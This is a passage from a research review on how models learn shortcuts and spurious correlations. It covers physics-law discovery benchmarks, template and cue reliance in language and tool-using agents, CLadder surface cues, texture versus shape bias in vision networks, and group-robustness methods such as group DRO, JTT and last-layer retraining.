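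Some models trained on more varied data also do better with physics. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that five of six pretrained video models reproduced the physical laws it tested when given two seconds of earlier video. Two models trained from scratch fitted the data more closely but failed on unfamiliar scenes that the pretrained models handled. The paper also notes that predicting from a law requires a starting state, so a model that has learned the law may still produce a wrong video because it misestimated the state. A wrong estimate of the state could also explain a wrong force.

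Good performance in control tasks can be as misleading as good prediction. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied agents that learn an internal model while controlling simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum. Some earned high rewards even though their internal models went wrong within a few steps. When the researchers removed one agent's other trained parts and used only its internal model for planning, its reward fell sharply on two of the tasks it had learned from images. This is compatible with the theorems that derive a world model from an agent's choices, because the information about the world could be in the parts that choose and evaluate actions.

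### Discovering a law by experiment

Language models can also run experiments and propose a law in words and code. This tests what a model can work out with tools and new data, rather than what it has already learned from prediction. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. To pass a world, a model had to predict new trajectories and explain the law correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them in at least one of five attempts. GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately but passed fewer worlds (22% and 36%). With more than four rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5's predictions continued to improve but its explanations did not.

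*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) describes an agent on the same benchmark that predicted every test trajectory to within the noise but named the wrong force law. It had experimented only under conditions where the right and wrong laws produce the same motion, the same problem as with Kepler and Newton.

Newer models still show a gap between prediction and explanation. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 26 research problems. GPT-6 Astra nearly equalled human scientists in predictive accuracy, at 47.4% against 48.8%, but its proposed mechanisms supported only 29.4% of the scientific insights experts were looking for, compared with 69.7% for the human solutions. The comparison favours people, since the experts drew some of these insights from the human research, and each agent had only four hours per problem. But agents with the same predictive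 accuracy also differed considerably in how much they explained. Claude Fable 5.1 matched Astra's accuracy and scored 42.4% on insights.

Models find laws less often when nobody tells them to look. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let twelve models explore simulated rooms where one law of physics had changed so that, for example, two balls rose when they came close together. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs, and the other eleven models never did. When the researchers told Astra to find a law and gave it a clue about the room, its success rate rose to 28.6%. Even without that help, its experiments nearly always supported its reports, but the reports often described only part of the law.

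### Experiments that could settle the question

The most useful next experiment on orbits would test whether training on varied data has the same effect as shortening the window. Researchers could train a long-window network on stars of different masses and give some planets a sudden push at a random moment. For example, a planet on a circular orbit that gains 10% in speed moves onto an ellipse that reaches 1.53 times its old distance and takes 42% longer to complete. A single ellipse fitted to positions from before and after the push would predict badly, but the law of force stays the same throughout.

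The researchers would then run the inductive bias probe and alter the force encoded in the network to see whether the predicted path bends by the amount Newton's law requires. If the network passes both tests, varied data can lead a general-purpose learner to the law without a specially chosen window. If it instead learns to detect the push and fit a new ellipse, it will predict well but fail the tests, as critics would expect. A network with a three-position window, the shortest that could reveal the star's mass, would be a useful comparison. But its success after a push would prove little, because its window would soon contain only positions from after the push.

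For language models, the test should use invented laws, so that a model cannot answer by remembering a textbook. Each model would first see data that two laws explain equally well. It could then choose an experiment and see the result before predicting what happens under conditions where the two laws give different predictions. Without the experiment, even a perfect reasoner could not tell which law was true.

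## Which accidental regularities do trained models rely on?

A sound rule and an accidental regularity in how the data was assembled can fit the same observations equally well. Changing only the accidental regularity helps show which of the two a trained model relies on.

### Sentence patterns as a guide to the subject

A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech, such as "adverb, verb, name, verb". If nearly all the geography questions in a training set follow one template and the cookery questions follow another, a model can identify the subject area from the grammar alone. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built training data with this flaw to test whether language models would rely on it.

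The researchers took pairs of related names, such as Paris and France, from a database derived from Wikipedia. They used a different template for each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work. They kept the wording vague because a phrase like "is located in" would have revealed the subject area by itself. In one template for countries, the first name "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples, then tested whether the models could still supply the second name when the sentence changed.

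They used five versions of each prompt. The table illustrates each version with a simpler question and gives the scores of the largest model, which has 13 billion weights.

| Version | Illustration | Score with the familiar template | Score with another area's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
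| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The last column is the main control. It keeps the same pair of names but uses a sentence template from another area, such as the one for genres. Accuracy with the exact wording fell by more than half, so the model was not simply recalling that Paris goes with France. The antonym scores suggest that meaning mattered little, since replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference when the template was familiar.

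Grammar was only part of the explanation, though. The model scored 0.84 on paraphrases, so merely unfamiliar grammar did much less harm than a template from another area. The model also failed on most sentences of random words, although these kept the familiar template. Antonyms tend to appear in the same contexts as the words they replace, so the model may have relied on both grammar and vocabulary.

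The vague wording also limits what the experiment shows. "Paris is associated with" has many true endings, and in the training data only the template and the name indicated which one was expected. A model that followed the template was making good use of its data. The experiment is strong evidence that language models readily learn this kind of cue, but it doesn't establish how often the cue is useful in ordinary training data.

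Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested models as their developers had released them, on tasks from FlanV2, a collection that puts its examples into a fixed set of prompt templates. They couldn't tell which templates a commercial model had seen, so they tried every template on each example, counted those that produced a correct answer as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar, and reworded both sets. On a task that involved classifying short messages as positive, negative or neutral, OLMo-2 7B scored 0.85 on familiar templates reworded with synonyms and 0.48 on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36.

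This evidence is much weaker. Sorting the templates by whether the model succeeded makes some gap likely, because a prompt that fails will often fail again when reworded, whatever the reason. On a second task, GPT-4o scored 0.89 with antonyms in familiar templates but only 0.44 with synonyms. Both versions keep the same grammar, so reliance on grammar can't explain the difference. Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no drop with synonyms on either task. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

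### Agents that search when they see a label

A shortcut can also affect the steps a model takes to reach an answer, and checking the answer may not reveal it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Spurious Tool Use* with an agent that could search the web and run Python code. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward in the model's own attempts. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

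The training set contained 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python is useful. In each run, the researchers attached one irrelevant cue to every factual question and to none of the mathematics problems. They then gave the agent new mathematics problems, each with and without the cue, and recorded how often it searched the web.

| Cue | Harder problems, with cue | Harder problems, without cue | School problems, with cue | School problems, without cue |
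|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Instruction on formatting the answer | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

Each problem is its own control, so the extra searches must come from the cue. The web-index label had little effect on an agent trained on the same questions without any cue, so the label's mention of the web does not by itself explain the extra searches.

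The question already shows whether it is about history or algebra, so the cue adds essentially no information about which tool to use. The agent learned to respond to it anyway, much as earlier networks relied on a digit when the photograph beside it was equally informative. Checking final answers would hardly have revealed the agent's reliance on the web-index label, since the agent solved 83.0% of the school problems with the label and 84.4% without it. The formatting instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

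Attaching code-like labels to the mathematics problems during training did not have the corresponding effect. When these labels appeared on factual questions, they increased the use of Python by at most about 5 percentage points, roughly as much as in agents trained without them. Yang and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because a cue becomes attached to a tool only once the agent has learned to use that tool well. During training, the agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The cue's meaning also mattered. Attaching code-like labels to the factual questions increased searches by no more than 3.5 points.

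The competence explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between two tasks that differ in many other ways. Yang and colleagues used a single model with 7 billion weights and trained it once under each condition. A more direct test would use easier mathematics, on which the agent does improve, and check whether the code-like labels start to trigger Python.

Yang and colleagues also varied the share of training examples with the formatting instruction that were factual questions. When the share was 80%, the instruction increased searches on the harder problems by 11.7 points. At 70%, it had no effect. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

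Their remedy was to reward the choice of tool as well as the answer:

total reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × number of unnecessary tool calls

A second model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether a competent model could have answered without each call. A correct answer after one unnecessary search now earned 0.5 instead of 1. With this reward, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems that contained a cue, and its accuracy stayed about the same or improved. However, the reported results cover only mathematics, where an agent that had stopped searching altogether would score just as well. The method also needs a judge that can already identify which tasks require which tools.

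### Reasoning about causes or recognising the recipe

CLadder is a program from 2023 that generates causal reasoning problems. It picks a causal graph, a type of question and a set of probabilities, then writes the problem in words and calculates the answer, which is always yes or no. Researchers can test models on newly generated problems, which the models can't have memorised, but these can still follow the same patterns as earlier ones. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, asked whether models score well on CLadder by reasoning causally or by knowing these patterns.

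Several patterns give away the answers in a set of 9,866 generated CLadder problems. A model can solve many problems about the average effect of a treatment by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even when the text lists seven probabilities. In problems about collider bias, two unrelated things appear connected because of how people were selected. For example, talent and good looks may be negatively correlated among film stars if either can make someone famous. The answer to these problems depends only on whether the question asks if one thing affects the other or asks if it doesn't.

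To measure how well a model can perform using such patterns, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. Its only inputs were surface features, such as the length of the problem, a few of the probabilities, and whether certain phrases appeared.

| Type of problem | Random forest | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
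| All types | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

They also fine-tuned four open language models with between 3 and 32 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 52% and 64%. All four exceeded 80% after 2,000 published CLadder examples and 94% after 16,000. The examples gave only a "yes" or "no" answer, with no working. Clarke and colleagues point out that the small and large models improved at about the same rate, which they would not expect if the models were learning to reason. This is suggestive, but even a small model might be able to learn the reasoning these problems require.

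Fine-tuning on 4,000 CLadder examples also improved the open models' performance on CounterBench, an independent collection of counterfactual problems with abstract names. Their scores rose from about 50%, which is chance, to between 59% and 72%. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79% on CounterBench, so some surface cues evidently carry over between the two benchmarks. Performance on a different benchmark is usually better evidence of a general skill, but because of these shared cues, this transfer is not evidence of reasoning. The gains probably come largely from such cues, although the results don't rule out some improvement in reasoning.

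Clarke and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the leading commercial models, which may have seen CLadder data in training. When they deleted the background conditions and the causal graph from the problems, the accuracy of five of these models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Small changes in wording could also have large effects. GPT-5.2 always answered one problem correctly, but its accuracy fell to about zero when they changed "hard-working" to "working".

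The evidence that models rely on surface cues is weaker for the commercial models than for the fine-tuned ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 69.7% on collider problems, where the surface cue is perfect, but 93.4% on deterministic counterfactuals, where the random forest did no better than chance. The leading models also scored at chance on CounterBench, and Clarke and colleagues infer that these models do not use the same cues as the random forest. Many CLadder stories fix the direction of an effect in advance, so a model that guesses well without the numbers may still use them when it has them. On the type of problem that showed sensitivity to wording, GPT-5.2 scored 75% when it answered immediately and 99% when it reasoned first, so much of that sensitivity may be limited to immediate answers. It remains unclear why models that do well on CLadder's counterfactuals fail on CounterBench's.

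### Old bird names and the nineteenth century

Training can also teach a model something much broader than the examples seem to contain. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the model gives a name used in the 19th century but not today. When asked about other subjects, the model then behaved as if it were living in that century. It named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

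Betley and colleagues explain the result in terms of probabilities, though they don't claim to be able to predict such effects in advance. Suppose a 19th-century speaker would give one of these names half the time and a modern speaker one time in a hundred. A single example then favours the 19th-century speaker by 50 to 1, and three examples favour that speaker by 125,000 to 1. But a third possibility fits the examples just as well, namely a speaker who is old-fashioned about birds and modern about everything else. The odds between the broad and the narrow explanation are

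p(broad | data) / p(narrow | data) = [p(data | broad) / p(data | narrow)] × [p(broad) / p(narrow)]

The first ratio on the right is about 1 however many bird names the data contain, so the data barely change the odds. Betley and colleagues suggest that the odds heavily favour the broad explanation from the start. GPT-4.1 was pretrained on many texts by 19th-century writers and presumably none by people who are old-fashioned only about birds.

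This account also suggests that adding a few modern answers to other questions to the training data could change the outcome. If the broad explanation starts 100 times as probable as the narrow one, and a 19th-century speaker would give a modern answer to another question only 1% of the time, two such answers would make the narrow explanation about 100 times as probable as the broad one. Fine-tuning does not follow this calculation exactly, so the numbers are only illustrative.

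The model's response is reasonable as an inference about a text. A document's date affects both the bird names it uses and the number of states it gives, so someone who finds a page of archaic bird names in a library book should expect the rest of the book to be old too. A model that treated the names as arbitrary strings would have no reason to change its answer about the states. In this respect, the experiment supports the view that language models learn the structure behind their data.

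38 is the wrong answer to give a user today. Betley and colleagues chose the names, which makes the training data more like an intervention than an observation, so the names provide no evidence about the date. But nothing in the 208 examples shows that somebody chose the names for an experiment. The error is therefore mainly that the model applied an inference suited to found text to text that someone had constructed.

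### Texture and outline

Image recognition is a long-studied example of possible shortcuts. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their colleagues compared people with more than 200 neural networks in a study published in *iScience* in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories to separate shape from texture and other internal detail. Some versions were black silhouettes, and others showed a texture such as fur without an outline. A third kind filled the picture with many small copies of the object, which preserved its internal details but destroyed the overall shape. The networks were consistently worse than people at recognizing objects from the silhouette alone, and none reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions.

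This shows that the networks are poor at using outlines alone, but not that they rely on texture when both are present. A better test is to give an object the texture of a different one. The earlier study *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* did this with 40 silhouettes, and the network VGG-19's first choice of label matched the shape for only 5 of them. Texture mattered more for animals, and shape mattered more for man-made objects.

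Whether texture counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose. Fur is part of the cat, unlike the lake behind a duck, and a network that uses it will usually be right. Relying on fur is a fault if the network is meant to recognise objects the way people do, but if the aim is generalisation, it is a fault only if the network has to recognise cats in silhouettes, cartoons or fog.

A network can also be good at using both shape and texture, which a test that pits one against the other would not reveal. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, 2025) uses pairs of pictures that show different objects but are made from the same small patches, so only the arrangement of the patches can distinguish them. A network gets credit only if it recognises both objects. The 86 networks tested differed in this ability.

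Researchers disagree about the cause of the weakness. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks favour texture because of their architecture and that more data will not change this. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that the *iScience* study also describes the gap as structural, but that its leading hypothesis is that the gap comes from training on large sets of still images, where texture reliably predicts the label. Testing 200 networks doesn't settle the question, because networks with similar training data could share a weakness that comes from the data.

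Some evidence favours a change in training. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) evaluated networks trained on image sequences from several viewpoints, together with information about the viewer's movement. These networks matched human accuracy in three-dimensional shape experiments. Surface markings look different from each angle while the object's shape stays the same, so this kind of training may favour shape. The result is compatible with Kayyam, whose claim covers only one family of networks, but it shows that not all neural networks share the weakness.

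### Does scale reduce reliance on shortcuts?

In the fine-tuning experiments, larger models did not appear less likely to learn a shortcut that worked on their training data. In the study by Shaib and colleagues, using another area's template lowered accuracy by 0.51 for the model with 1 billion weights, 0.41 for the one with 7 billion and 0.54 for the one with 13 billion. But larger models were better at handling paraphrases of familiar templates, where accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.84. In the CLadder experiments, the model with 32 billion weights learned the patterns about as quickly as the one with 3 billion.

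These tests are narrow because the largest model tested is small by current standards and the researchers chose training data that contained the shortcut. The CLadder scores of commercial models cover a wider range and have risen steadily since 2023. However, newer models differ from older ones in size, training data and use of reasoning, and may have been trained on more CLadder problems, so the trend doesn't show how much scale contributed.

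Greater capability can make some unwanted generalisations possible. A model that knew nothing about the 1880s could not have answered that there were 38 states. If Yang and colleagues are right about competence, an irrelevant label can trigger a tool only after the agent has learned to use that tool well. Marty and colleagues' theory predicts that, with more data, a network can first move away from a simple shortcut and later towards a more elaborate one.

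Data variety appears to matter more than model size. With the same agent and the same number of examples, reducing the link between the formatting instruction and factual questions from 80% to 70% removed the unnecessary searches. Larger training sets may reduce reliance on shortcuts if they include more cases where the accidental link fails. A larger model has no such cases to learn from if the link always holds in its training data.

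## Do retraining and reweighting remove shortcuts from classifiers?

When a spurious correlation fails in a few training examples, engineers can make those examples count for more. The best-known methods for removing shortcuts from image classifiers do this, and researchers usually compare them on the Waterbirds dataset.

### Why average accuracy hides the failure

The 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds fall into four groups of very different sizes:

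| | Over land | Over water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | about 3,500 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | about 1,060 |

Waterbirds over land make up 1.2% of these pictures. A classifier that got all of them wrong could still score 98.8% on new pictures with the same mix of groups. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, but errors on 40% of a group this small lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

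The same thing happens with medical images. *SpurCon* (2026) reports that one baseline classifier for ISIC 2020, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, had a higher average accuracy than the paper's own method but a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Waterbirds is easier to work with than most real datasets. Researchers use a separate validation set to choose settings such as how long to train, and Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in both that set and the test set. They warn that choosing settings would be harder if the validation set were as skewed as the training set.

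### Minimising the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) · [sum of ℓ(θ; x, y) over the n_g training examples in group g]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and g for a group, such as waterbirds over land. In the earlier example, the background rule misclassifies only 5% of all pictures but every mismatched one, while the shape rule misclassifies 10% of each group. Group DRO therefore favours the shape rule.

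Sagawa and colleagues train the network as follows:

1. Label every training picture with its background as well as its bird type, which gives four groups.
2. Give all the groups equal weight.
3. At each step, multiply a group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network in proportion to these weights, then repeat from step 3.

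If η is 0.01 and one group's loss stays 1 unit above the others', that group's relative weight grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 100 steps.

A large network can defeat this objective, like the penalty in invariant risk minimisation, by memorising every training picture, which brings every group's loss close to zero. This happened on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature was gender. Group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented memorisation by adding a strong penalty on large weights. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO but fell to 37.8% with ordinary training, because fitting the common groups made the network less accurate on the rare one.

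The model still tends to do worse on new pictures from small groups than on those it saw in training. To compensate, adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the group's size in the training set, gives small groups more priority. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but the labels do not have to be exactly right. In another test on CelebA, the researchers replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. This produced 64 groups, and the worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was still 78.9%.

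### Repeating the first model's mistakes

Labelling the background of 4,795 bird pictures is manageable, but CelebA has 162,770 training pictures. The method in *Just Train Twice*, known as JTT, avoids labelling the training set by using a first model's errors to find the exceptions:

1. Train an ordinary network and stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network on data in which each of those examples appears several times and every other example appears once.

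Early stopping matters because a network that has memorised the data makes no mistakes for the method to collect. If the first network misclassified all 56 waterbirds over land and nothing else, including each of them 19 times would make them about as common as waterbirds over water. In practice, it can also misclassify blurred or mislabelled pictures, and the method repeats those too.

Across two image tasks and two text tasks, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points, closing 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The method still depends on people to identify the groups, because the paper finds that group labels on a small validation set are essential for choosing when to stop training the first network and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassified.

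### Retraining only the last layer

In most classifiers, the last layer multiplies each feature from the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed correcting only these final weights. The method, called deep feature reweighting or DFR, has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
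2. Assemble a small set of other examples in which all the groups are the same size.
3. Freeze the earlier layers and train a new last layer on the balanced set.

The bird example shows what this does. Suppose the earlier layers produce two features, shape and background, each scored +1 for waterbird and −1 for landbird. For accuracies of 90% and 95%, the best final layer is

score = 2.2 × shape + 2.9 × background

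where 2.2 and 2.9 are the natural logarithms of 9 and 19. In balanced data, the background is right only half the time, so its best weight is zero, while the weight on shape remains 2.2.

DFR works only if the earlier layers already supply a usable shape feature. Its success therefore implies that the original network could recognise the bird, but that its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

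However, the networks in these experiments started from weights trained on ImageNet, whose photographs include many kinds of birds, so DFR's success doesn't show that a network trained from scratch on Waterbirds would have learned the bird's shape. Networks also sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by training the new classifier on features selected from all the layers.

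### Why a balanced set matters

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the new data were as unbalanced as the training set. They called this a "free lunch" because it seemed to require no group labels. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) set out to explain the improvement.

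The experiments supported neither part of the initial hypothesis. The first part was that long training might squeeze the features of each class towards a single average dominated by the common groups, which would bias the original last layer. The features did not collapse like this even after more than three times the usual training. The second part was that new examples would remain spread out, so a new last layer could settle on the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. A new last layer had still not reached that boundary after ten times the usual number of steps, and a group's margin was a poor guide to its accuracy.

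Hill and colleagues then varied the group balance directly while holding the amount of data constant. Rare groups ranged from 5% to 100% of the size of the common groups, in both the original training set and the retraining set. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original. On Waterbirds and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the worst-group accuracy of the retrained and ordinary networks followed the balance of their data in nearly the same way, with correlations above 0.9.

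This explains much of the seemingly free improvement. The earlier Waterbirds experiment took its retraining data from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. Another method, automatic feature reweighting, uses unbalanced data but multiplies each example's weight by exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label. If γ is 4, a picture with p = 10% counts about 35 times as much as one with p = 99%. Since the original network does badly on rare groups, this weighting also makes the data effectively more balanced.

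Equal group sizes are not always best. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues also leave open how ordinary training produces both core and spurious features, and how better balance leads the last layer to reweight them.

### How the methods compare

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) compared several methods on Waterbirds and two other image collections, MetaShift and NICO++, in which objects are linked to their surroundings. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and its "history" column contains the original results of Sagawa and colleagues.

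| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, 2019 (history) | Waterbirds, 2026 | MetaShift, 2026 | NICO++, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 63.7% | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 91.4% | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | validation set only | – | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Generated backgrounds | training and validation sets | – | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

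The last row is Yadav and colleagues' own method. The comparison didn't include JTT, which needs group labels only on the validation set.

Last-layer retraining did at least as well as group DRO on all three collections, with far fewer labels. *Just Train Twice* had treated group DRO as an upper limit for methods without group labels on the training set, but these results suggest it isn't. The large gains on Waterbirds don't carry over reliably to other collections. Group DRO beat ordinary training by about 21 points on Waterbirds but by only 6 on MetaShift and 1 on NICO++.

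Differences of a few points between specialised methods mean little, because the same method can score very differently in different evaluations. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, list group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds, 13 points below the figure in the table. Their number comes from a 2023 benchmark. Their own method scored 91.2%. Some birds in Waterbirds are also mislabelled, as Hill and colleagues note, which makes very high scores harder to interpret.

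Specialised methods have done less well in broad comparisons than in the papers that introduced them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the results of earlier independent benchmarks as mixed, with ordinary training sometimes matching or beating the best specialised methods.

Simple changes to ordinary training can help a great deal. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites evidence that balancing the classes, without any information about groups, can improve worst-group accuracy. But the method of balancing matters. Balancing Waterbirds by discarding landbirds at random would keep only about 1,110 of them, with about 56 over water instead of 184, so the data would contain fewer counterexamples to the rule that background predicts bird type. Hill and colleagues found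 that this kind of class balancing hurts worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

### When counterexamples are scarce

The usual benchmarks contain dozens or thousands of examples in each rare group. Delzer and Bender tested what happens with far fewer. In eight of their nine tests, each rare group had only 8 of the 800 training pictures and 2 of the 200 validation pictures. The ninth test used real microscope images of ovarian follicles, and its smallest group had 93 training pictures.

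Besides group DRO and last-layer retraining, they tested counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which generates counterexamples. For each picture, a program searches for a small, realistic change that would reverse the classifier's decision. A teacher judges whether the true label has changed. If removing a lake changes the classifier's decision from "waterbird" to "landbird", the teacher answers that the bird is still a waterbird, and the altered picture is added to the training set with its original label.

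The table gives worst-group accuracy in four of the tests, followed by the average over all nine.

| Task | Spurious feature | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a small square bright or dark? | Background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Is the person smiling? | Watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour tint | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
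| Which type of follicle is it? | Follicle size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Average of nine tests | | 22.3% | 35.8% | 48.4% | 63.4% |

No method was best in every test. CFKD had the highest average but made the cancer classifier perform worse on its worst group. Last-layer retraining did best on the follicles, where it had the most data. It was at a disadvantage elsewhere because Delzer and Bender gave it only a balanced subset of the original training set, which contained 32 images in eight of the tests.

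CFKD also had a teacher, which the other methods lacked. The teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so it could already tell the right feature from the shortcut. Bender also helped develop CFKD. The results are good evidence that new examples can help more than reweighting eight old ones, but they don't show that CFKD can find the right feature without such a teacher.

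Any method that relies on validation accuracy for rare groups is also unreliable when those groups are tiny. With two pictures in a group, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one lucky answer can determine which version of a network an engineer keeps.

Somebody also has to know or guess the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically with SpRAy, a technique that makes a heat map of the pixels behind each decision and clusters similar maps. It worked well when the spurious feature was the background's brightness, but in four of the nine tests its labels were too poor to use. Even when the labels were usable, their accuracy for rare groups could be as low as 20%.

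Groups become much smaller when a dataset has several spurious features, which Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) list among the main limits of reweighting in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Suppose a dataset the size of Waterbirds has several spurious features, each of which matches the label in 95% of pictures independently of the others. About 240 pictures contradict any one feature, but only about 12 contradict both of two features. With three features, the expected number of pictures that contradict all of them is below one, so there may be no such picture for reweighting to emphasize.

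### Making counterexamples and inferring groups

In the extreme case, the training data contain no counterexamples. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 64.9% on the usual Waterbirds data and 46.4% when every bird in the training pictures appeared against its matching background. Last-layer retraining cannot help in the second case unless somebody supplies pictures of birds against mismatched backgrounds.

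Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, got around this by preparing the network before it saw the matched pictures. They started with models that had learned to associate images with text, and used a property of these models' embeddings. The embedding of a bird over a lake is close to the sum of a bird part and a lake part. Their method has three steps:

1. Paste a cut-out object onto many random backgrounds and average the resulting embeddings, so that the differences between backgrounds largely cancel.
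2. Train the network to produce that average for the same object on any background.
3. Freeze the network and train a simple classifier on the matched pictures.

Worst-group accuracy exceeded 90%, although the classifier in the third step was trained without any mismatched pictures. But the first two steps had already exposed the network to counterexamples, in the form of birds on random backgrounds from the same two photo collections that Waterbirds draws on. Only about 50 cut-out objects were needed for nearly the full benefit.

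One of Zaazou and Thomas's control experiments shows that benchmark scores can be misleading. When they replaced the averages with two arbitrary targets, one for each class, the network still scored 90.2% on the worst group of a synthetic test, but its worst-group accuracy on real photographs from a different source was 11.7%. Ignoring the pasted backgrounds did not guarantee that the network had kept useful information about the objects.

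Yadav and colleagues used an image generator to give each training picture four new backgrounds. They first trained the network to represent the versions of one picture similarly, then applied group DRO. On Waterbirds, this scored 0.2 points above last-layer retraining, well within the variation between runs. The gain on MetaShift was larger, at 81.7% compared with 78.3% for the best earlier method in their comparison. Leaving out the first stage of training lowered the Waterbirds score to 89.6%, so adding varied pictures did not produce the full benefit by itself.

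Other researchers try to infer the groups instead of creating new pictures. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much closer each picture's features are to the average for its own class than to the average for the other class. It splits the training set at the median difference and treats the halves as two environments for invariant risk minimisation. The half with the smaller differences should contain more pictures that contradict the shortcut. *ProME* saves several versions of the network during training, retrains the last layer of each on group-labelled validation data, and keeps the one with the highest worst-group accuracy.

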